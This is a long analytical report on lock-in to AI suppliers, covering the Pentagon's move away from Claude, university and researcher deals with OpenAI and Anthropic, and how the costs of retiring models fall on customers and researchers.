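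Michael told a podcast how Pentagon leaders came to see this as a danger. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael wondered what would happen if the model refused a request in the middle of the next operation. He described a "whoa moment" when he found the department "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

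That same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In mid-February, an official admitted to Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other labs were behind in specialized government uses (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products at once but gave the Pentagon six months to do so. Hegseth also declared the company a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

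The contract offered little guidance for such a break. Prototype agreements of this kind fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, so the parties have only the exit and dispute terms they negotiated (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). Tillipman also cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until a replacement was ready if Anthropic had withdrawn it. Windsurf had no such powers when Anthropic cut its supply of Claude.

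Anthropic sued, with mixed results. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by 2 to 1 on September 25, a month after a judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation and blocked the government-wide ban (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

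### Six months to replace Claude

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American, for *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, that installing a different model on a classified network takes minutes. The work around the model takes longer. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes many months because of the security approvals.

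In a Reuters story published by Air Force Times, Joe Saunders, who runs the security contractor RunSafe, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The story also reported that Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven because its prompts and workflows came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Some staff did not want to switch. Some said Claude was better, and one contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Developers did not want to lose the agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data. Some employees delayed replacing Claude because they were still building workflows with it, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to stall in the hope of a settlement.

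The resistance fits Tillipman's idea of behavioral lock-in, although nobody had given these users a promotional price. But the Pentagon's own official had called the alternatives inferior, so some of the resistance reflected a real difference in quality. Many users had also spent months learning where Claude goes wrong and would have had to do the same for any new model. Kahn worried that during the transition people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes and miss those of its replacement.

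Some users moved quickly anyway. Within days, an investor in defense startups said ten of its companies had stopped using Claude for defense work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. By March 20, a colonel had said the Marine Corps would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (2026). The largest operations took longer. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving the tools used in the war with Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

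*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion, reports that the department had ordered its systems cleared within 180 days of March 6, which was September 2. On September 10, Michael said that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved, that Maven had moved months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon was therefore still using Claude on some classified systems after its deadline, and planned to continue for up to four weeks past it. On October 11, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in a television interview that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's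 AI*).

The move took about half the minimum time that Saunders had estimated for certification. This may be partly because Saunders was describing whole new systems, whereas Palantir kept Maven's surrounding software and changed the model and the parts built on it. Leaders who wanted the work done may also have pushed approvals through. Michael did not explain whether the 90 percent figure counted systems, users or requests. If it counted systems, the remaining 10 percent could include the hardest to move.

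Reports conflict on how well the replacements perform. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster. That comparison probably favors the replacements, since the department had little reason to install new versions of Claude after March. Another official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with a personal Claude account at home as in four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the Pentagon's internal platform, which offers no API access, agents or connection to email, and those limits would also slow down Claude.

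No figure for the cost of the move has been published. One official told Reuters that staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, a switching cost that does not appear in contracts. The department also had to order its contractors to find out how much they relied on Anthropic before it could tell them how to stop. The dependency tracking that Tillipman recommends would already have given it that information.

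### What the Pentagon could do that others can't

The move shows that a large organization with demanding security rules can leave a frontier lab in about seven months. But the Pentagon's leaders wanted control over how they could use the model and might have paid almost any price for it, so their decision doesn't provide a useful upper limit on what switching cost.

Pentagon staff also had no choice. One official said of colleagues who complied, "No one wants to end their career over this." A company's managers can issue a similar order, but they would have to justify the lost productivity, and employees who prefer the old tool would argue for keeping it. A civilian agency that switched to save 20 percent would face the same resistance, with a much weaker reason to override it than the Pentagon had.

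The Pentagon also had suppliers competing to replace Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the designation, and the department soon brought in xAI. Labs value a military contract enough to send engineers and adapt their products. They would do less for a town government with 300 employees, which might get only a sales representative and a help page. But the town would have far less to move. If its staff only used a chatbot in a browser, they could switch to another in an afternoon and lose little beyond their saved projects.

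The way the military used Claude probably made the move easier. Kahn described it as closer to a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, running on top of existing software and appearing only in certain places. The loudest complaints came from people who had built agents and automated workflows. As more agencies build these, a migration in 2028 could take longer than the Pentagon's did, even if the models are easier to swap.

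Both people who described the result have an interest in it. Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic and then the move away from it. Sankar's company, Palantir, sells the platform the Pentagon now uses to switch between models, and he attributes Palantir's commercial growth to that ability. Neither has a reason to dwell on problems, though Michael's admission that a tenth of the work had missed the deadline makes the account more believable.

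Michael now thinks the Pentagon was wrong to rely on any single model, from any lab, because the leading model changes so often. The department uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and people who build applications choose among them. This costs more, since someone has to test prompts on several models and get security approval for each. Civilian agencies can copy part of this approach cheaply while OpenAI and Anthropic sell discounted tokens with no minimum. An agency that sends even a tenth of its real work to a second lab would have an approved supplier and some trained staff to fall back on if its main supplier raised prices or a president banned it.

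## University and researcher access deals

Universities and their researchers get frontier models on special terms in three ways. Some universities license a chatbot for everyone on campus, some join research consortia that a lab pays for, and individual researchers apply for credits or free subscriptions. Only the campus licenses reach nearly as many people as the federal deals.

### California State University's ChatGPT license

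California State University (CSU), which has more than 470,000 students and 63,000 faculty and staff, has OpenAI's largest contract with any university, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California State University renews controversial system-wide contract with OpenAI* (2026). The contract pays for ChatGPT Edu, which has higher message limits and stronger data protection than the consumer product. CSU signed the first contract in January 2025 without competitive bidding, according to Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026), and renewed it in May 2026.

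| Period | Users covered | Price | Price per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 40,000 | $1.92 million | $96 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 500,000 | $15 million | $30 |
| July 2026 to June 2029 | 675,000 | $13 million a year | $19 |

CSU's price per user fell by more than a third when it renewed its contract with OpenAI, whereas a lab exploiting a locked-in customer would have raised it. CSU's spokesperson, Amy Bentley-Smith, said the new price was also "substantially lower" than any other vendor's, according to LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*. If so, CSU had a good reason to stay apart from switching costs. The University of California's Davis campus got a similar cut, from $240 to $144 per seat, according to its *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms*. But its new contract also set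 daily usage limits and a weekly credit allotment, so part of the saving may come from buying less usage.

CSU's low price per user also doesn't show how many people never signed up. Staff and students had activated a little over 140,000 accounts by September 2025, according to The Orion's *Chatting it up with high priced bots*. Torres (2026) reports in *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* that roughly 47 percent of staff and students had activated accounts a year later. That is about 250,000 people, at $52 each per year. Activation figures count an account opened once the same as one used daily, and they can't show whether students learn more. CSU is running 63 faculty-led projects on teaching with AI, which may eventually help show whether they do.

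CSU's contracts make it easy to leave, at least on paper. Under the first, CSU could decline a renewal with 30 days' notice, or quit with a partial refund if an update seriously reduced what the product could do. It would also have owed nothing further if the state legislature stopped funding the contract. The renewal lets CSU cancel every year. After the first contract ended, CSU would have had 30 days to export its data before OpenAI deleted it. The exported records would be useful for an archive, but professors would have to rebuild any custom chatbots they had made inside ChatGPT.

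In the first contract, OpenAI also certified that it does not sell "loss leaders" in California, the state's legal term for certain products sold below cost, such as those meant to attract other business. The certification resembles the federal rule on buying-in but doesn't limit later prices. The license may not have been sold below cost, because the first contract capped GPT-4o, then the main model, at 10 messages every five hours, according to Cal State Fullerton's *ChatGPT General FAQ*. OpenAI also spent almost nothing on people who never logged in.

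The bound on premiums gives a rough idea of how much more than a rival OpenAI could charge CSU. If switching required one hour of retraining for each of the 63,000 employees, at $50 an hour, the switching cost S would be $3.15 million. If the rival charged the same $39 million over three years, CSU would accept a premium of up to about 8 percent. Courses redesigned around ChatGPT would raise that figure. Students would also have to relearn some things, but their time doesn't appear in CSU's budget, so administrators may give it too little weight.

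### Critics and defenders

Faculty delivered a petition in January 2026 urging CSU to cancel its OpenAI contract, complaining that ChatGPT Edu was "not designed, trained, or optimized for education." The system also faced $144 million in budget cuts, and the license costs about 9 percent of that. Martha Kenney, a professor at San Francisco State, said general-purpose chatbots are a poor fit for a university that teaches people to produce reliable knowledge and cite their sources. Katie Karroum, an officer of the statewide student association, had expected the chancellor's office to meet with students and was shocked when the first deal was announced, according to KPBS's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026). San Diego State students were still protesting in October, according to Hyson's *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (2026).

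Administrators replied that the university's advisory committee on generative AI had unanimously recommended renewal, and that access to good AI tools is a matter of equity. Two Chico State professors, Nik Janos and Zach Justus, argued that without renewal, some students would have only the limited free version, and staff and students would have less protection for personal data and research.

Most of this dispute is about whether a university should buy a chatbot at all. A cheaper offer from Google or Anthropic would not satisfy Kenney, so the critics' failure to stop the renewal is weak evidence of lock-in to OpenAI. It is better evidence that an institution finds it hard to give up a tool once a quarter of a million people have accounts.

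### Two dollars a head

The University of California (UC) agreed in November 2026 to buy ChatGPT Edu for all its students and faculty for $1.2 million a year, a deal faculty called "unwise", according to LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026). The deal covers more than 300,000 students and 265,000 faculty and staff for one year from December 1, according to Faisal's *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). That is about $2 per person, a ninth of what CSU pays. Campuses had previously bought their own licenses.

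This is the closest academic equivalent of OneGov. At the $144 per seat that UC Davis was paying, covering everyone would cost about $81 million a year. UC would not pay that, because it could instead buy seats for only the heaviest users. But taking the tool away from students who had relied on it for a year would be awkward enough to give OpenAI some bargaining power in late 2027.

UC may have an alternative by then. LAist's *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that UC and the state's community colleges are discussing expanding their own AI services, partly to save money and partly to protect data. Even a weaker in-house chatbot would help in a negotiation, since it would cover routine work if OpenAI's next price were too high.

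### NextGenAI and lab-funded research

OpenAI launched NextGenAI in March 2025 with 15 institutions, including Harvard, MIT, Oxford, Howard University and the Boston Public Library. It promised them $50 million in research grants, computing funds and API access, an average of about $3.3 million each, according to *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025). The announcement sets no conditions on publication or intellectual property, so any such terms would be in OpenAI's agreements with the individual institutions. The University of Michigan's deal includes joint research projects with OpenAI, according to the university's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research*.

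Some universities pass the money on and choose the projects themselves. University of Mississippi's *UM Joins International Collective to Advance AI in Education, Research* (2025) describes the university's plan for its own grant competition. Texas A&M's Institute of Data Science also held a competition, but TAMIDS's *2025 Call GenAI Research for Education* (2025) restricts the credits to research on generative AI literacy. Winners had to spend the credits within a year and could also get up to $2,000 in unrestricted funds. Texas A&M had already chosen AI literacy as its theme for NextGenAI, so the restriction may reflect the university's priorities more than OpenAI's.

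The terms are stricter where researchers need a lab's data. In June 2026, OpenAI invited outside economists to join its Economic Research Exchange, which pays a $25,000 grant plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant, or $70,000 for a six-month project (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers keep their independence in design and analysis, but they see OpenAI's usage data under a non-disclosure agreement, share interim findings and coordinate publication "through the agreed OpenAI review path." OpenAI says the review is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are ordinary conditions for access to sensitive data, but "appropriate context" could be interpreted broadly.

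An economist can replace a $70,000 grant with money from another funder, but only OpenAI can supply records of how people use ChatGPT. This arrangement therefore creates more dependence than a larger sum in credits would. However, OpenAI's list of topics includes concentration and platform dependence in AI markets, which a lab trying to avoid awkward questions would probably have left out.

### Credits and free seats for researchers

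Individual researchers can apply for API credits or for seats, which are subscriptions to a chat product. In each program, the lab alone decides who gets them.

| Program | What it gives | How long it lasts | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in credits | 12 months | Researchers at academic, research or nonprofit organizations |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | Six months for grants up to $20,000 | Researchers, after a biosecurity check |
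| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Three Plus seats | Up to 12 months | Science, mathematics and engineering faculty and postdocs |
| Claude Team plan for scientists | Up to 25 free standard seats | 12 months | Heads of academic or nonprofit labs in similar fields |

OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* asks for a research question and how the applicant plans to use OpenAI's products. According to the *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, staff review applications every three months and check whether the proposal fits the program's research priorities and whether the institution is genuine. Researchers can't take their credits with them if they change universities, and they have to apply again if they run out. Anthropic reviews science applications monthly and judges the team's credentials, the likely impact and whether Claude suits the task. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, $20,000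 would pay for about 1.7 million summaries of a 1,500-word memo, which is enough for a large study, while $1,000 would cover a pilot.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI exempts recipients from its usage policy, even for red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic follows its usual enforcement procedures when an account triggers too many violations, and OpenAI tells suspended researchers to appeal. OpenAI lists misuse of its models among its research interests, so it may suspend an account for carrying out a study it invited. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research on its API but reserves the right to take "appropriate actions" over publications about security or misuse.

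Recipients of Anthropic's science credits must take part in surveys and interviews, and must let Anthropic use their names and photographs in advertising indefinitely. Anthropic can cancel the program at any time. The rules don't give it a right to review papers before publication.

The free seats build habits more directly, because a whole research group works in the same product every day. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) requires a payment method at sign-up and renews automatically after 12 months at whatever the price is then. Anthropic emails the account's administrator before the free year ends, but a group of 25 that misses the email could face a monthly bill that no grant has budgeted for. A lab can also lose the offer if it goes 90 days without a successful request to Claude.

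OpenAI's program for academic researchers shows how quickly free offers can shrink. In July 2026 OpenAI offered 100,000 researchers free access to its best models and let each approved applicant invite four collaborators (OpenAI, *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*). The models included GPT-5.6 Sol Pro (Axios, *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*, 2026). By August OpenAI had more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 seats and was putting new applicants on a waitlist (University of Oklahoma, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, 2026). In November it cut new awards from five seats to three, all on its Plus plan, though earlier recipients kept their terms (OpenAI, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*). Research groups that rely on a second free award for their second year are therefore taking a risk.

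### Habits, budgets and research questions

Student habits are the most widespread form of dependence here, but the licenses didn't create most of them. In CSU's 2025 survey, 84 percent of responding students used ChatGPT when most students and staff had not activated a licensed account, so many were evidently using it on their own. Keen users may have been more likely to respond, but the gap is wide. The renewal may do more to spread the habit beyond campus, because graduates can now keep ChatGPT Edu for up to a year. That helps those looking for work, but it also carries the habit into their first jobs, where the employer would pay.

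Money constrains the universities themselves more than habit does. At UC Davis's seat price, CSU would pay $97 million a year for all 675,000 users, or $36 million for only its 250,000 account holders. Even the lower figure is nearly three times its present bill, at a time of budget cuts. CSU's three-year deal protects its price until 2029, and it can cancel each year, so it could switch to a cheaper rival before then.

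The effect on research questions is harder to assess, because nobody can count the studies that researchers would have done with different funding. The terms do favor certain work, though. Both labs' free seats go to the natural sciences, mathematics, computing and engineering, which leaves out historians and sociologists. Anthropic gave its credits mostly to biology until August 2026, when it opened them to more fields (*Expanding support for scientists*). A researcher comparing Claude with ChatGPT also needs credits from both labs, or other money. Studying a single lab's model is easier, but the results may be impossible to reproduce after the lab retires that model.

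The CSU contract limits research more explicitly, forbidding the use of ChatGPT's output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's. CSU researchers may train classifiers on that output for internal use, but a computer scientist who trained an open chatbot on ChatGPT's answers and released it would breach the contract.

### Small institutions and several suppliers

The best argument for these programs is that some recipients could not otherwise have afforded the tools. This applies well to CSU's students and to OpenAI's $1,000 credits, which favor researchers with little money. The argument is weaker for Harvard, MIT and Oxford, which could have paid for their own API use. OpenAI's July program was open only to universities with high research activity, which excluded many small teaching colleges.

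Many universities also use several suppliers. CSU's AI program includes agreements with Google, IBM and Adobe, so its OpenAI contract evidently leaves it free to deal with rivals. The OpenAI deal is the largest, and an agreement with Google doesn't mean that courses use Gemini. But universities can keep a second supplier in use more easily than most companies can. A professor can give two chatbots the same assignment to see which does it better, and teaching students to compare them is reasonable.

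## Model retirement and forced migration

California State University can cancel its ChatGPT contract every year, but it cannot make OpenAI keep a particular model running, and neither can a startup or a bank that pays full price. Labs often withdraw a model a year or two after releasing it, and Google has withdrawn some within months. Even a customer that wants to stay with one supplier therefore has to change models, and it usually pays for the work itself.

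### From notice to shutdown

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-5 follows the usual sequence. When OpenAI announced the shutdown in June, it emailed customers using the model and added GPT-5 to a public list of deprecated models, which still work but have a shutdown date. The list recommended a replacement, and customers had six months to find every place where their software called GPT-5, test the replacement and switch.

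Finding the calls to a retiring model can take a while when many teams in a company share an account. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains how to export a spreadsheet of usage by model, and OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can check. Companies that build on a lab's models also have to warn their own customers. Make, which sells automation software, told its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any automation still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date.

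The recommended replacement can change while a customer is testing it. In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5 users, but by mid-November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A customer that had spent the summer tuning its prompts for GPT-5.6 Sol could still use that model, but OpenAI will probably retire it before GPT-6.1 Sol.

Some replacements don't last long either. On June 1, 2026, Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash and suggested Gemini 3.5 Flash as a replacement, which it withdrew from the same API four months later. In April, OpenAI told users of a speech model to move to the model's December 2025 version by July 23. On October 1, it announced that it would shut that version down in January 2027.

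OpenAI and Anthropic return an error when a program calls a retired model. Google now often sends the request to a newer model instead, as it did when it withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash on October 8. The customer's application can keep running, but its behavior may change before the customer has tested the new model. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, also lists several changes that could break existing programs when Google reroutes Gemini 2.5 Pro requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

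Resellers reroute requests too. In *does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?*, a customer of the hosting company Vercel asked on its forum whether the Gemini 3 Pro that Vercel sold was genuine. Vercel replied that it had switched requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro at the same price to keep customers' applications running. That would probably suit a shop with a simple chatbot, but a hospital that had validated one particular model might prefer that its requests fail.

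### How long models last

Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before retiring a model, while OpenAI promises six months for generally available models. But Anthropic also publishes the earliest date each current model could be retired, usually a year after release. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, will stay available until at least September 22, 2027. A company that adopts a Claude model at launch therefore knows it has about a year, while OpenAI's customers know only how much notice they will get.

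Google's terms depend on where the customer buys. Google Cloud, which mainly serves businesses, announces a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new customers from using the model a month before that date. It retired the first version of Gemini 1.5 Pro exactly one year after releasing it. Google's developer API, which is easier to sign up for, has recently retired models much faster.

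| Model | Released | Withdrawn | Lifetime | Days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 13, 2023 | October 23, 2026 | 40 months | 184 |
| GPT-4o | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months | 92 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | January 14, 2027 | 21 months | 92 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months | 183 |
| Claude Opus 3 | February 29, 2024 | January 5, 2026 | 22 months | 189 |
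| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 19, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 12 months | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 17, 2025 | December 1, 2026 | 17 months | 29 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 2 months | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | 2 months | 14 |

The release dates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models come from their snapshot names, so they can be a few weeks early. The Google rows cover the developer API and are based on its release notes.

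OpenAI gave customers three months' notice that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half the six months its own rules promise for generally available models. The rules allow an exception for safety or compliance, but OpenAI's list of retirements does not show whether it applied.

Anthropic has kept its promise to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but its notice periods have become shorter. It gave about six months' notice of the retirements it announced in the first half of 2025, and 60 to 62 days for every one announced since December 2025.

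Google's statements have been the hardest to plan around. On September 18, 2026, it limited its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users and told them the models were "not deprecated". Six weeks later it deprecated two of the models, and on December 1 it began rerouting requests sent to those two. It also advertised an introductory price for Gemini 3.7 Flash that would last until December 31, but withdrew the model in October.

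The short lives of Google's newest models probably did less harm than it appears from the table. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 days after Gemini 3.7 Flash, so few customers had time to build much on 3.7 Flash. Customers could also still use 3.7 Flash through Google Cloud in mid-November, according to the *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

Other resellers also set their own retirement dates. In *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026*, Snowflake planned to drop OpenAI's o4-mini six months before OpenAI did. But it had kept Claude Sonnet 3.5 until the end of March, five months after Anthropic retired the model on its own API. Buying through a reseller can therefore sometimes give customers more time to migrate.

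### Retired tools and tuned models

Labs also retire the software around their models. OpenAI withdrew or replaced several developer tools in 2026:

| Tool | What it did | Notice | End | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants API | Ran chatbots that kept their conversations on OpenAI's servers | August 2025 | August 2026 | OpenAI's newer APIs |
| Videos API | Gave access to the Sora 2 video models | March 2026 | September 2026 | None |
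| Agent Builder | Let customers design agents | June 2026 | November 2026 | Other OpenAI agent tools |
| Evals | Tested models on customers' own tasks | June 2026 | November 2026 | Promptfoo |
| Reusable prompts | Stored customers' prompts | June 2026 | November 2026 | The customer's own code |

Some of these changes reduce lock-in. A customer that moves its prompts into its own code can take them to another lab more easily, and Promptfoo can test models from many labs. But a customer that rebuilds an Agent Builder project with OpenAI's other agent tools has done the work of migrating and is as dependent on OpenAI as before. OpenAI offered Sora's customers no replacement, so they had to find another supplier or give up the feature that used it.

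Agents can break even when the model stays much the same. On September 17, Google released a new version of its Antigravity agent that renamed the tools for reading, writing and searching files. It planned to shut down the old version 18 days later. Customers who ran those tools on their own computers had to rewrite the code that handled them. Google had labeled the agent a preview, so customers had some warning that it might change.

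When OpenAI shuts down a base model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions, so customers have to tune a newer model. But OpenAI is also closing its self-serve tuning service. It stopped accepting new organizations in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. On January 14, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and every tuned version of it. Customers who miss the January 6 cutoff will have to rely on prompts or train a model from another supplier.

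Google ended tuning on its developer API in May 2025, when it shut down the last model that supported tuning there. Google Cloud still offers tuning and added Gemini 3.8 Flash to the service in November 2026. Customers can therefore keep tuning Google's models by moving to Google Cloud, a more elaborate platform where they may come to depend on other Google services too.

### Leaving when the old model closes

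In the earlier example, a retirement cut the startup's extra cost of leaving from $240,000 to $140,000. The cut is larger when the upgrade is expensive. Suppose that moving a company's product to its lab's newer model would cost $150,000 for new prompts, tests and staff training. Moving to a rival would cost $200,000, because the company would also have to get the rival approved and reconnect its tools. While the old model is running, leaving costs $200,000 more than staying. Once the lab announces the retirement, staying costs $150,000 as well, and the difference shrinks:

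extra cost of the rival = rival's migration cost − upgrade cost = $200,000 − $150,000 = $50,000

Suppose the rival would charge $100,000 a month and the company plans two years ahead. The retirement lowers the premium the company will accept before leaving from 8.3 percent to 2.1 percent, and the rival could cover the whole $50,000 with credits. But once the company has spent the $150,000 on upgrading, leaving costs $200,000 again.

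The calculation assumes that the company already knows how well the rival's model would work. If it spends $30,000 on a trial whose results it can't reuse, the extra cost rises to $80,000 and the ceiling to 3.3 percent. That is still less than half the usual figure, so a retirement announcement is a good time to run a trial.

The saving also depends on how hard the upgrade is. If the upgrade cost only $10,000, switching to the rival would still cost $190,000 more, and the retirement would hardly matter. So few projects in Kim's sample may have changed provider because most could stay by changing a few lines of code. Customers with tuned models or complicated agents have much more reason to look elsewhere.

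Labs try to make upgrades easy. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, can move a project to the recommended replacement by itself, and Anthropic publishes a guide for each migration. Both save customers money but also reduce the advantage of switching to another lab. Google's rerouting goes furthest, because a customer that does nothing stays with Google, whereas it would have had to choose if it had received an error message.

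**The lab sets the retirement date.** A company can take advantage of the $50,000 gap only if it has time to move. Suppose upgrading takes six weeks and moving to a rival takes five months because of a security review. Six months' notice is enough for either. With the 60 days that Anthropic promises, or the 92 that OpenAI gave for GPT-4o, the company has to upgrade first. If it still wants to leave, it pays $350,000 in total. Short notice can therefore make it impossible to leave when leaving would be cheapest. A company can avoid this by getting a second supplier approved before it needs one.

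Customers can also receive a deadline before there is a suitable replacement. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness app wrote that Google's recommended models could not process data in Canada, as the app required. Google brought Gemini 3.8 Flash to its Canadian data center on November 9. *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro* came from a customer who faced a June 2026 deadline and could find only previews of newer models. Google kept serving the old models until December. It shut down the preview of Gemini 3 Pro in March with only 11 days' notice, so moving to that model would have been a mistake.

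Migration is also a recurring expense. At $150,000 every 14 months, the company in the example would spend about $10,700 a month on upgrades, roughly a tenth of its model bill. It would still face this expense if it changed labs, because the rivals retire models too. It could avoid forced migration by running its own copy of an open-weight model for as long as it liked, but it would miss the improvements in newer models. Many customers would choose to upgrade every year or so anyway, so retirement mainly hurts those whose product already works well and gains little from a better model.

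### Why labs retire models

Labs mostly attribute model retirement to computing costs. Anthropic wrote in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. Each model needs chips that hold its weights, even when few customers use it. Google gave a similar reason for limiting access to its Gemini 2.5 models. OpenAI has cited declining use of old models and a wish to simplify developers' choice of models.

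These reasons are believable, since labs have often been short of chips, and customers benefit when a lab uses its chips for better models. But they don't explain why a customer willing to pay for an old model should lose it. OpenAI partly accepts this, because it may sell some developers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. It doesn't publish a price, and the option probably suits only large customers, who may be able to keep an old model by paying more.

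Safety can also justify retiring a model. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their newer models as safer, and a lab that discovers a dangerous flaw in an old model should be able to withdraw it quickly. But a lab could use this exception to shorten any notice period, so customers would be better protected if the lab had to give its reason.

### Studies that nobody can rerun

Unlike most businesses, researchers need old models to repeat experiments, which they can't do with a different model, even a better one.

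Model retirement became a public issue in March 2023, when OpenAI told users it would shut down Codex in three days. Codex was then the name of an early model that wrote computer code, and many computer scientists had built studies on it. After researchers protested, OpenAI temporarily kept it available through its researcher access program. OpenAI's present rules would allow such short notice only for safety or compliance reasons.

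In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat a 2024 paper's experiments on summarizing code, but the Codex model used for most of them was no longer available. They could still test part of the work on a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2024 paper's method, which added automatically extracted facts about the code to the prompt, had originally improved the summaries. On the later version, it still helped a little with Java but gave worse results than a simpler method for Python and PHP.

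Angermeir's team started with 85 papers from two leading software-engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five of the 18 ran. The team repeated each experiment up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study. It partly reproduced two of the five studies and could not reproduce the other three.

Retired models were only one of the obstacles. They affected five of the 18 papers, while missing files affected six and incompatible software versions another six. Many of these studies would have been impossible to repeat even if OpenAI had kept every model running. But researchers can control the other problems, while they can't control whether a model is retired. The five reruns cost less than $600 in total, which even OpenAI's $1,000 research credit would cover, but credits don't give researchers access to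 retired models. OpenAI has since shut down the snapshots that Angermeir's team used for four of the five studies, so nobody can repeat those reruns exactly either.

### How much research depends on retired models

*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem across research on language processing. It covers all 74,029 papers published since 2018 in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, as of June 2026. An open-weight model listed the AI models used in each paper, and the researchers matched these to the labs' published retirement dates. When they checked 100 papers by hand, the lists were about 95 percent accurate.

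They found 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenAI's models appeared in 95 percent of these.

| Closed models used in the paper | Papers | Share of the 20,575 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one deprecated | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| At least one already shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| All shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

The top two rows overstate how many papers can no longer be checked. The study did not record what each model was used for, so a paper that used GPT-4 only to label a few examples counts the same as one entirely about GPT-4. A conclusion can also be right even if the experiment behind it can't be rerun. Someone could test the same idea on a newer model, and if it still holds, the finding is probably more useful than before.

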